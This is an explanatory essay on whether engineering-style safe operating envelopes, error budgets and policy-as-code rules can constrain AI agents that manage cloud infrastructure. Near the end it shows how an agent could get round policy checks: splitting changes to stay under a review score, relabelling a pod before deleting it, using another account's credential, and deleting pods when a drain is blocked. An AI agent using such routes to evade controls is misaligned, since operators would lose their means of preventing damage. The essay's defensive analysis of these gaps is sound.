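# Can safe operating envelopes be specified for software infrastructure?

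## What is a safe operating envelope, and what does it need to work?

A safe operating envelope is a set of system states that operators accept as safe, bounded by limits on measured variables. The idea comes from physical engineering. Aircraft have limits on speed and on the angle at which the wings meet the air, reactors on temperature and pressure, and power grids on frequency and voltage. Instruments measure these quantities continuously, and a protective device can act when one of them nears its limit.

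Software infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and cloud accounts that online services run on, mostly lacks such quantities. Companies nevertheless now let AI systems, called infrastructure agents, issue commands that change it. Whether anyone could specify a safe operating envelope for such an agent depends on what an envelope consists of, which is easiest to see in a physical example.

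### Grid frequency

Alternating current in Great Britain has a nominal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, explains in its *Frequency Risk and Control Policy* (2020) that frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, by an amount proportional to the mismatch. Frequency is therefore a single measure of the balance between generation and demand across the country.

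In *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, gives the grid's normal frequency range as 49.8 to 50.2 Hz, which is an internal guideline, and the statutory range as 49.5 to 50.5 Hz. During the heatwave of June 2026 the frequency fell as low as 49.66 Hz, below the guideline range but within the statutory one. At 48.8 Hz relays start to disconnect customers automatically. NESO's *EU NCER* (2025), the British plan for defending the grid, requires 5% of national load to be disconnected at that point and at least 50% by 48 Hz.

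The relays last had a serious test on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire and, at almost the same time, the grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts (MW) of generation. E3C, a joint committee of government, regulator and industry, describes the event in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020). The operator held just over 1,000 MW of backup. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the relays disconnected about 900 MW of demand, cutting power to more than a million customers. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the strike, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes. Simulations suggested that the grid also lost about 550 MW from small local generators, which disconnected either with the customers or through an unidentified mechanism.

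Disconnection is the last resort. According to the energy regulator Ofgem (2026), the British security standard requires NESO to consider a defined list of "secured events", such as the sudden loss of a large generator. If any of them would push the system past a limit, NESO has to change the system's state beforehand.

### The formal definition

Control engineers write the state of a system as a list of numbers, *x*, and define the envelope as the set {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}, where the function *h* is positive inside the envelope, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the statutory frequency band, a crude choice would be *h* = 0.5 − |*f* − 50|, which gives the remaining distance in hertz from the frequency *f* to the nearest limit.

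In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call a system safe with respect to such a set if every path that starts inside the set stays inside, which mathematicians call forward invariance. This is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, as opposed to a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. This notion of safety came from software. Ames and colleagues trace it to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of programs.

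Staying within limits at this moment does not make a state safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has hit nothing, so it breaks no limit, and yet no driver could save it. They therefore distinguish the allowed states (the car has not hit the wall) from the safe ones (the car can still stop). If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking available, the car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, and the safe set is

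*h* = 2*ad* − *v*² ≥ 0.

At 50 metres from the wall, with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 102 kilometres an hour. With brakes half as strong, it is 72. Weaker brakes shrink the envelope because it depends on both the system and whatever controls it. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety in this sense is undefined without a controller.

The same mathematics gives a rule for choosing commands. In the version of Ames and colleagues, a command is acceptable if it does not make *h* fall faster than a limit that depends on *h*. Far from the boundary *h* may fall quickly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The rule therefore gives, for each state, the set of commands that keep the system inside.

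### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers often want to use a controller that they cannot prove safe, because it is too complicated or because it learned its behaviour from data. The Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) sums up as "using simplicity to control complexity", lets them do so without proving anything about that controller. A monitor watches the system and the untrusted controller's commands, and it lets each command through if a simple, trusted fallback controller could still recover the system afterwards. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the fallback.

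Hobbs and colleagues describe how a system of this general type saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot, who was the untrusted controller in this case, lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

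### Four requirements

Both the grid relays and Auto GCAS would fail if any of four things were missing.

An envelope needs measurable variables with known limits. Auto GCAS has to know the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and it carries a digital map of the terrain. The designers also had to decide when a recovery should start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a threshold: a recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. The limit also shouldn't be too cautious, because pilots may switch off a system that intervenes unnecessarily. One pilot thought a single false recovery would be enough to make them do so.

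An envelope needs a forecast of how an action will change those variables. Whether the car is safe depends on its predicted stopping distance as well as its current distance from the wall. Auto GCAS computes the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path would hit the terrain. Forecasts become less accurate further ahead, so Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between predicting over a long horizon and computing a large safe region in advance.

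A safe operating envelope needs a fallback that keeps the system inside it. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit, and each can stay in that state indefinitely. Engineers usually prove the fallback correct in advance, though *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace that proof. A fallback can also do harm, so the requirements for Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" and forbid the avoidance manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling.

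Finally, a safe operating envelope needs a check that no action can bypass. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle, so the guarantee is lost if the operating system they run on crashes. The grid's relays meet this requirement well because they respond to a fall in frequency whatever its cause. Auto GCAS meets it only partly, because pilots can turn it off. Its designers found that the off switch helped pilots trust the system, which is a good reason to give pilots one, but that reason doesn't apply to an untrusted program.

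### How operators change software infrastructure

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. Most companies now rent servers from a cloud provider, which divides large machines into many virtual ones. Files and settings, together called configuration, determine which program runs on which server, which network addresses may connect, and who may read which database. The control plane is the part of a platform that accepts and carries out configuration changes, while another part serves users' traffic.

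Many control planes are declarative, meaning that operators specify the state they want rather than the steps to reach it. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, an operator might declare that five copies of a program should run. A loop in the control plane compares the declared state with the actual one and acts to close the gap, for example by starting another copy if one crashes. Engineers call this reconciliation, and it resembles the feedback control of a thermostat. But the loop doesn't check whether the target is a good one, so if someone types 0 instead of 5, it shuts down all five copies.

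Every change reaches the control plane as a request through a programming interface, a fixed set of messages that one program may send to another, such as "create this server" or "delete this database". AI agents make changes this way too. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an AI agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model produces text, a tool turns the text into a request, and the answer goes back to the model. Brooker stresses that the model can change things only through its tools.

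### Where the analogy strains

In a physical system, nearby states behave alike. A car that is slightly faster needs slightly more room to stop. The theory of Ames and colleagues relies on this property by assuming that *h* is smooth. Software configurations lack it, because a small edit can change behavior greatly. For example, a network rule that admits an address range ending in "/24" covers 256 addresses, but deleting the 4 makes it cover more than a billion. Three hundred yes-or-no settings allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and "close to the boundary" has no obvious meaning among them.

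The list of variables also changes. Grid operators monitor frequency decade after decade, but cloud providers keep adding types of resources, and Kubernetes lets any team with the necessary rights define more. A complete envelope could therefore become incomplete within days.

The lack of warning is probably the most serious difference. In 2019 the British grid frequency had to pass through every value between 49.5 and 48.8 Hz as it fell, so a relay could be set to act at a threshold. One second before a command deletes a database, processor load, memory use and response times are all normal. In the formal definition, *h* jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero, so a device set to act when *h* becomes small never acts. Software does have continuous measurements, such as the share of requests that fail, but they register this kind of damage only after it has happened.

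A safe operating envelope for software is still possible in principle. Hobbs and colleagues also define safety for systems that move in discrete steps, where the current state and the command determine the next state. The monitor has to compute the next state before the command runs and refuse the command if that state lies outside the envelope. Safety then depends almost entirely on forecasting the next state correctly and on every action going through the check.

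### The claim that policy rules are a flight envelope

Companies that sell policy engines think these tools already solve much of the problem. A policy engine checks each proposed change against rules written in a machine-checked language, an approach known as policy-as-code, and allows or refuses the change. Nirmata, whose products build on the Kyverno policy engine for Kubernetes, compares these rules to a flight envelope in *Why Infrastructure Is the Hardest Place to Deploy Agentic AI* (2026). It argues that a pilot uses judgment to navigate, but the flight envelope is "fixed, enforced, and non-negotiable", and infrastructure should work the same way. An agent may reason flexibly, while the rules around it give the same decision every time in the same context. Nirmata also says that a fleet of more than a hundred clusters (groups of machines under one control plane) can generate hundreds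 of potential agent actions a day, too many for people to review one by one.

Policy rules can supply the unavoidable check if the agent has no way around them. In Brooker's design, the agent's environment blocks all network traffic except through one gateway, which applies the rules. Some rules also limit outcomes. If the gateway permits only one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the maximum loss from refunds can be calculated, whatever instructions an attacker has slipped into the agent's input.

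The comparison is weaker on the other requirements. A flight envelope limits the state of the aircraft, while most policy rules limit the command. Auto GCAS allows dives and intervenes only when one comes too close to the ground. Hazard analysis also starts from the idea that the same command can be safe or destructive depending on the situation. Nirmata gives the example of a rule that lets an agent only scale replicas (change the number of running copies), and only in approved parts of the cluster. Taken literally, the rule permits scaling to zero, which takes the service down. A better rule would set a minimum, but somebody has to know the right minimum, and it may depend on the service's current traffic. A rule that uses live traffic data comes closer to an envelope, but like an envelope, it needs measurements and forecasts.

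### Physical envelopes have gaps too

The physical standard is imperfect too, since accidents also happen with every monitored variable in range. On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that voltage and frequency had been within acceptable limits until 12:03. Oscillations then began, and the operators damped them. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the damping measures raised the voltage, but it stayed within its operational range. At 12:32:57 generators began to disconnect themselves because of high voltage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it for the rest, and within twenty seconds about 2,000 MW had disconnected.

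Automatic disconnection of customers worked in both countries but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls, but this blackout started with high voltage. The expert panel also found that Spain's upper voltage limit, 435 kilovolts on the main network compared with 420 in Portugal, was too close to the level at which generators disconnect.

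## Can service targets and error budgets serve as the safety variables?

The share of users' requests that succeed is the closest thing software has to grid frequency. Operators can measure it continuously, many kinds of failure lower it, and most companies already have some idea of how low they can let it go. Google built a discipline called site reliability engineering (SRE) around such measurements and published its methods in a series of books.

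### Indicators, objectives and budgets

Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes a service level indicator (SLI) as a carefully defined measure of some aspect of a service, such as how long requests take or the fraction that fail. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for that measure, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. An SLO usually has the form "indicator ≤ target", as does an envelope's limit.

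Google considers a target of 100% unrealistic and undesirable, because a team whose service may never fail can hardly change anything. The error budget is the amount of failure that an SLO permits. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks. With an SLO of 99.9%, it may fail 1,000 of them. For an outage in which every request fails, the budget is easier to express as time. Over 30 days, the same SLO permits 43.2 minutes of complete outage.

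If *N* is the number of requests in the period and *E* the number that failed, the remaining budget is

*h* = (1 − SLO) × *N* − *E*.

In principle, the remaining error budget can serve as *h* in the formal definition of an envelope. But the limit is softer than a physical one, because nothing happens to a server when its error budget reaches zero, whereas the grid's relays act at their threshold. Google treats the choice of target as partly a business decision. It also warns teams against doing much better than their SLO, because users come to depend on the extra reliability. For that reason, it has deliberately taken Chubby, one of its internal services, offline.

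### Burn rate

A monthly average moves too slowly to serve as an alarm. In a demonstration described in Elastic's *Kubernetes observability*, two bad software releases used 88% of a 30-day error budget in one day, while the indicator still stood at 99.56%, above the implied target of 99.5%. Engineers therefore watch the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the error rate that the SLO allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. A total outage under a 99.9% SLO has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

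Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, or 1.44% of requests failing under a 99.9% SLO. It also recommends paging when a service uses 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6) and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1).

Simpler alarms can go off needlessly or miss serious failures. An alarm that goes off whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes could do so 144 times a day in a service that meets its SLO. An alarm that waits for errors to persist for ten minutes never goes off if the service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget. Google's preferred version requires a burn rate above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes,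 so the alarm starts quickly and stops soon after the errors do.

This alarm works fairly well for sudden failures. In a total outage, the hourly average passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds, with 98% of the budget left. The alarm fails for very strict and very loose targets. An SLO of 99.999% allows 26 seconds of outage a month, which is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data. Google concludes that only the system's design can protect such a target. With an SLO of 90%, even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

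### Freezes and rollbacks

An error budget policy sets out what a team does when the budget is used up. In Thurgood's example, for an online game, the team halts every change and release except security fixes and highest-priority repairs until the service is back within its SLO. The reasoning is that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so fewer changes should mean fewer outages. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a drastic last resort and suggests other steps first, such as moving some of the developers' time from new features to reliability. Thurgood's example also requires the team to write a review after any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, with at least one top-priority task addressing the root cause.

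A freeze is a weak fallback in the Simplex sense. It stops people from making things worse but does nothing to repair the service. The budget also recovers with time, because old failures drop out of the four-week window even if nobody has fixed their cause.

Automated rollback is a stronger fallback and uses the same signals. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a Kubernetes controller that monitors an SLO on latency, the time users wait for a reply. When the slowest 1% of requests become too slow, the controller looks for the responsible component and checks whether anyone changed it in the previous 240 seconds. A planner, which can be ordinary code or a language model, then proposes one action from a short fixed list. Separate code checks the proposal against quotas and policy, records the current state and carries out the action. If things get worse, it reverses the action.

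Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER on a four-machine cluster by releasing a faulty version of a program. In five runs the fault consumed processor time, and in five it only slowed replies. ARBITER restored the previous version in all ten. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds copies of a program when processor load rises, either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing. The result is encouraging for faults that show up as slowness within minutes. A fault that took an hour to appear would fall outside the 240-second window, and Habibi and Leon-Garcia say ARBITER is not meant to fix memory leaks or wrong results.

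### What the measurements miss

SLOs do well on the first of the four requirements, measurable variables with known limits. An SLI is a number with an agreed threshold, and it tracks harm to users more closely than processor load does. How closely depends on how a team aggregates it. In an example from Google, a service answers a typical request in about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. An alarm on the average would have shown no change over a day in which those slow requests got much slower. Percentiles fix that problem but still combine all users. If customers use the service equally and one in 2,000 loses it for the whole month, 0.05% of requests fail and half the error budget for a 99.9% target remains.

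Low-traffic services have the opposite problem. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and sets off the alarm. Google suggests monitoring several of these services together or adding artificial requests, but acknowledges that both can hide real failures. One service in the group may be completely down without changing the total much, and artificial requests may succeed while real ones fail.

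A harder problem arises when a system is failing its users but its monitor reports it healthy. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and defined gray failure as a state in which at least one application detects a problem that the system's own monitor does not. They believed that it lay behind most cloud incidents. In one case, virtual machines lost their network connections, possibly because of a driver bug. The program responsible for restarting them did not detect the failure, because the machines' regular "alive" messages reached it by a local route that avoided the broken network. Recovery began only after a user complained.

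Redundancy can make gray failure worse. Suppose a request needs answers from 20 servers, and each message travels through one of four central switches at random. If one switch silently drops some packets, a request has a 1 − (3/4)²⁰ chance, or about 99.7%, of using it at least once. A switch that stopped altogether would do less harm, because the network would route around it.

Automatic recovery can also spread the damage. In another Azure incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a bug hid this from the program that distributes data. The program kept sending data to the server, which repeatedly crashed and restarted until a failure detector removed it. This left less free space on the remaining servers, so more of them failed in the same way.

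Measuring at the user's end would catch much of this. Huang and colleagues recommend probes that imitate what applications do, though probes add load to a system that may already be struggling. They also consider it infeasible for a cloud provider to measure everything its customers' applications observe. In their 2024 conference talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang were still presenting cases of the problem from Azure. Google now searches support tickets, forums and social media for complaints. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Detectr, a system that groups such complaints with a language model, was the main way engineers learned of many outages. Monitoring complaints is a useful backstop, but it detects a problem only after enough people have been affected and complained.

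Monitors can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in the software around a working AI agent, describes 67 checks that had run empty commands for months without anyone noticing. The remedy was to break things on purpose and see whether the checks reacted.

### No forecast

SLOs do worst on the second requirement, forecasting what an action will do. A burn rate extrapolates from failures that have already begun, so it contains no information about a command that has not yet run.

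*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network and software operations, describes a gate that would let an agent act only if a forecast met two conditions. After the action, latency would have to stay below its limit with probability at least 1 − *ε*, and the remaining error budget would have to stay above a minimum. This is the discrete-step monitor of Hobbs and colleagues with service measurements as the state. The survey offers the conditions as examples and notes that anyone using them must still choose an estimation method, a time horizon and a threshold. Those choices are most of the difficulty, because the effect of a new program version on latency depends on code and traffic that nobody can fully model.

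A plain error budget policy also lacks an unavoidable check. Thurgood's policy sets rules for a team, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the numbers. A company can build the release freeze into its release system, but an agent with direct access to the control plane could bypass that system.

### Two changes that spend nothing

Suppose an agent deletes every backup of a company's database. User requests don't touch the backups, so every request continues to succeed and the error budget's burn rate stays at zero. An automatic rollback triggered by errors never starts, and it would have nothing to restore if it did. If the database's disks fail three weeks later, the budget starts to shrink only then, when the data can no longer be recovered.

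An error budget can improve when a private data store is opened to the public. Suppose the store has a 99.9% success target and has served a million requests this month with 900 failures, which leaves 100 failures in its budget. Strangers then find it and successfully download 200,000 documents. The budget grows to 1,200 permitted failures, of which 300 remain. If the operators then make the store private again and count the strangers' refused requests as errors, the remaining budget shrinks.

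*Agent SRE*, the web page of a software package for monitoring AI agents, has a similar example, in which the monitoring tool shows "HTTP 200, all green" while an agent approves a fraudulent payment. (HTTP 200 is the code for a successful reply.)

Choosing better SLOs helps only partly. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* cites a survey in which 87% of organisations used availability as an indicator, and it also recommends considering durability, the likelihood that stored data survives. But an indicator that counts lost data changes only when data is lost, so it would not change if someone deleted the backups, even though that makes a future loss more likely. Correctness, or integrity, has the same difficulty. A fast but wrong answer counts as a success unless something compares it with the right one. Google says that all systems should track correctness but that ensuring it is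 usually not the reliability engineers' job. An error budget hardly makes sense for confidentiality, since no hospital would accept leaking one patient record in a thousand each month.

Loss of redundancy is the least visible of these. If a service runs on three copies and an agent removes two, the third may well carry the load all night. Power grids have the same problem, since frequency stays at 50 Hz when the operator has no reserve left. Grid operators address this with a second rule, the list of secured events.

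### Leading indicators

Software teams have their own versions of that second rule. They track spare capacity, the number of working copies and the age of the newest backup, which determines how much recent work a restoration would lose. These are called leading indicators because they can change before users notice a problem.

*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that runs Elasticsearch, a search database. The agent prepares one plan for a disk that will be full in less than 24 hours, another for memory use trending above 85%, and a third for a machine that has been unreachable for more than five minutes. LangChain's *How we build an autonomous SRE Agent for Kubernetes Deployments* lists signs that something is about to break, including a service with only one copy and an autoscaler already at its maximum.

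Leading indicators such as disk usage cover more of the danger than error rates do, but each covers only part of it. The prepared plan for a full disk, for example, includes deleting old data. Deletion lowers disk usage, which triggered the plan, but disk measurements can't show whether the deleted data was needed. Anyone who uses leading indicators to guide an agent therefore has to choose one in advance for each thing worth protecting.

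Limits are also harder to set than for an SLO, because the amount of spare capacity needed depends on the time of day and on which failures the service should survive. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes alerts on departures from normal behaviour in place of fixed thresholds. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues, also at Google, report that this approach has proven challenging, because ordinary events such as a new feature can look like failures. Such alerts would also miss a service that has had no working backups for a year, because that state would look normal.

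One large advantage of leading indicators is that many are easy to forecast. Nobody can predict precisely how a new program version will change the error rate, but deleting a backup leaves one fewer. Before a delete command runs, a program can calculate how many backups would remain and block the command if the number would fall below a minimum. Rules that set capacity floors work the same way.

### Error budgets for AI agents

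The simplest way to apply error budgets to an AI agent is to let the service's remaining budget influence what the agent may do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a risk check that Google runs on every action an agent proposes. The check uses the error budget, current releases, open incidents and the time of day. Draining a cell (stopping traffic to one of a service's independent copies) might be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk during a regional peak. A separate control plane also verifies that enough capacity is available before it drains anything, whoever requests it.

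Another design gives the agent a budget of its own. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an SLO for an agent's decisions, with the budget

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*,

where *N* is the number of decisions. An agent with an SLO of 99.5% that makes 10,000 decisions a month may get 50 of them wrong. Invented actions, breaches of policy, steps outside the agent's permitted scope and cost overruns all count, along with ordinary failures. While the budget is healthy, the agent's freedom grows. As the budget shrinks, more decisions go to human reviewers, and when it is gone, the agent gets no new freedoms. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the agent-sre package, combines budgets like this with circuit breakers, which are switches that cut an agent off when it misbehaves.

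Current agents would probably use up such a budget quickly on difficult work. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running systems, agents fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of faults, depending on the agent and model. Even the best combination failed 21.5% of the time, while a 99.5% SLO would allow 0.5%. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark's faults are harder than most daily work and a failed repair doesn't always do harm. But the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, sometimes ignoring evidence of the real fault, and repairing the wrong thing in a live system may well break it. The agent with the highest repair rate could undo its actions and try again.

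A budget of decisions also has the same weakness as a budget of requests, because it counts errors but ignores their size. Deleting every backup is one bad decision, so it would use one of the 50 and leave the agent free to continue. The obvious fix is to weight errors by severity, as some systems do when they decide whether an agent's repair should stand. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) goes further and treats whether to act at all as the main decision. The agent may execute a repair, gather more evidence, escalate to a person or do nothing, but its choice must respect a limit on risk.

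*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) writes the trade-off as a formula. Among the possible plans *p*, an organisation would choose the one with the largest value of

E[*V*(*p*)] − *λC*(*p*) − *μ*E[*L*(*p*)] − *νH*(*p*),

where E stands for the expected value, *V* is the value of the result, *C* the cost, *L* the loss if the plan fails and *H* the human attention it needs. The weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν* are the organisation's own choice. Severity now counts, but only if someone can estimate it. The expected loss from deleting the backups is the probability of needing them multiplied by the value of the data, and an agent that believes the probability to be small enough will find the deletion worthwhile if it saves storage costs. The formula guards against this with a condition attached to it: whatever its score, a plan must satisfy mandatory security and policy rules as well as the SLO.

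## What can policy rules enforce at the moment of a change?

Mandatory rules that override an agent's judgement need a policy engine to enforce them. The most widely used engine in open-source projects is Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is free and works with many platforms. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 code repositories that use policy tools and found that OPA's rules made up 62% of the policy files.

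### From request to decision

When an agent asks Kubernetes to delete a pod, which is one running copy of a program, the request goes to the API server, the entrance to the control plane. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Primer via Examples* explains that the server first authenticates the requester and checks whether that identity may make this type of request. The server then runs admission control, the last check before the change takes effect. In this step, it sends the policy engine a document containing the requester's identity, the operation, and the object before and after the change.

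The engine holds this document as `input` and can also hold copies of other objects in the cluster as `data`. It evaluates all its rules and collects the messages from those that apply. If there are no messages, it allows the request. Otherwise it refuses, and the API server returns the messages to the requester. According to Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture*, a request fails if any admission check denies it, even when a later one would allow it.

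The following rule, in OPA's language Rego, forbids the deletion of anything with the label "production":

```
package kubernetes.admission

deny contains msg if {
    input.request.operation == "DELETE"
    input.request.oldObject.metadata.labels.env == "production"
    msg := sprintf("%v is in production", [input.request.oldObject.metadata.name])
}
```

The rule produces its message only if all the conditions between the braces hold. For the rule to work, the API server's configuration must also list deletions among the operations to check.

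If the pod has no `env` label, Rego treats the value in the second condition as undefined instead of reporting an error. The condition fails, no message appears, and the deletion goes ahead. The same happens if someone wrote `prod` instead of `production`. An operator could make the rule refuse every deletion unless the label reads `test`. This would protect pods without the label, but it would also block many harmless deletions.

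### Rules that need only the request

The production rule needs no information beyond the request, because the API server attaches the old version of the object. Rules like this are easy to write and test, since an author can give the engine a sample request and check the result. Harmful requests get past them mostly through gaps in the wording. A rule in OPA's primer is meant to refuse any pod whose program images come from outside a trusted registry, but it checks only the pod's main list of containers. It misses init containers, which run first and are listed separately. Foalem and colleagues give a rule that requires an `Env` tag on every Amazon server in a planned change, but it accepts any value, even a meaningless one.

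A rule of this kind can already fix part of the problem in Nirmata's example, in which an agent with permission to scale a service could scale it to zero. Kubernetes' access roles can't prevent this without forbidding scaling altogether. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an admission rule that forbids agents' accounts to delete workloads or set the number of copies to zero. The API server enforces the rule, so it still applies if an agent bypasses the gateway that normally handles its requests. The rule covers only accounts whose names begin with the agents' prefix, so an agent could evade it with a stolen credential for any other account.

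The rule still lets an agent cut a service from 50 copies to one. Preventing that requires a minimum suited to the service's current load, which the request does not include.

### The S3 outage and the capacity floor

Amazon added a minimum of this kind to one of its tools after an accident on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the team that runs S3, Amazon's file storage service, was investigating a slow billing system in the Northern Virginia region. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

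Those servers also supported the index subsystem, which records where every object in the region is stored, and the placement subsystem, which assigns storage to new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 could not serve requests in the region. The outage also disrupted other Amazon services that depended on S3, including launches of new virtual servers. Amazon had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected. Customers could read, list and delete objects normally again at 1:18 p.m. and store new ones at 1:54 p.m., four hours and seventeen minutes after the command. For the first two hours, Amazon could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard because the update tool depended on S3.

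A permission check would have allowed this command. The engineer was authorized to run it, the playbook prescribed the operation, and S3's operators had removed and replaced servers since the service began. Amazon later changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

The capacity floor is an envelope in the formal sense. If a subsystem has *n* working servers, needs at least *m*, and a command would remove *k*, the command is acceptable when

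*h* = *n* − *k* − *m* ≥ 0.

Servers can be counted, *m* is a known limit, and the forecast takes one subtraction. The check has to cover every subsystem that loses servers, because in 2017 the damage fell on subsystems the engineer did not mean to touch. It also relies on *n* and *m* being right, and removing servers more slowly gives people time to notice if they are not. The calculation was not new in 2017, but the tool began enforcing a minimum only after the accident.

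### Pod disruption budgets

Application owners can set a similar floor in Kubernetes, called a pod disruption budget. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives an example with three pods on three machines and a budget that requires at least two pods to be available. To reboot the machines, an administrator drains them one at a time, asking Kubernetes to evict the pods on each. The first eviction succeeds, and Kubernetes starts a replacement pod on another machine. If the administrator tries to drain a second machine before the replacement is ready, the command waits, because the eviction would leave only one pod available. If the cluster has no room for a replacement, the drain stays blocked until someone adds a machine.

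A pod disruption budget limits only evictions. Kubernetes does not apply it when someone deletes the pods directly or deletes the object that declares how many should run. An agent whose drain command keeps failing could therefore try a delete command instead, an ordinary troubleshooting step, and empty the machine. Cloud Native Now's *Pod Disruption Budgets* warns that many teams wrongly treat these budgets as guarantees of availability. An operator can close this gap by allowing the agent's account to evict pods but not to delete them or the objects that manage them, though the protection then also depends on those permissions being set correctly.

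### Several resources at once

Some harms come from a combination of objects that are each acceptable alone. In Kubernetes, an ingress routes requests for a web address to a program inside the cluster. If two ingresses specify the same address, one can receive traffic meant for the other, so a rule against this has to compare each new ingress with all the existing ones.

A rule in OPA's primer rejects a new ingress that shares an address with an existing one, but only if the two differ in both name and namespace (a subdivision of the cluster). This condition is meant to avoid comparing an ingress with itself during an update. As written, it also allows conflicting ingresses that have different names in the same namespace, or the same name in different namespaces.

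OPA can also miss conflicts between changes made at almost the same time. It checks each change against an "eventually consistent snapshot" of the cluster's objects, which may lag behind the real cluster. If two agents create conflicting ingresses almost simultaneously, OPA may check each one before the other appears in the snapshot and allow both.

Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written description, first produces a plan listing everything it would create, modify or delete, so a rule can consider many resources together. A tutorial by Open Policy Agent gives each plan a score. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks automatically adds 10 points and deleting such a group adds 100. A plan that scores below 30 can go ahead without review if it makes no changes to IAM, Amazon's system of access permissions.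 A plan with three new groups and one new server scores 31, so it needs review.

A plan that deletes the company's main database scores 0, because the list of weights does not include databases. The IAM condition never matches anything, because it looks for resources of the type `aws_iam`, but Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial teaches the method and its weights are only examples, but anyone who copies its code also copies these gaps.

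### History

An agent can also get past the score by splitting up a change. Deleting three servers in one plan scores 30 and needs review, but deleting them in three separate plans scores 10 each time, so all three plans go ahead. An agent can get past the production rule in a similar way by changing the label to `test` before deleting the pod.

To detect this, a rule would need a record of earlier changes, such as the total score over the past day. Neither the request nor the plan contains one. Operators would have to collect the record, decide how far back it should reach, and make sure agents can't alter it. The label is simpler to protect, since operators can forbid agents to edit it.

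### Coverage, exceptions and false refusals

Each of these rules exists because someone foresaw or had already suffered a particular harm. Amazon's capacity floor would not prevent a faulty update to the index. Refusal rules also allow everything they don't mention, so when a cloud provider introduces a new type of resource, usually no rules cover it at first.

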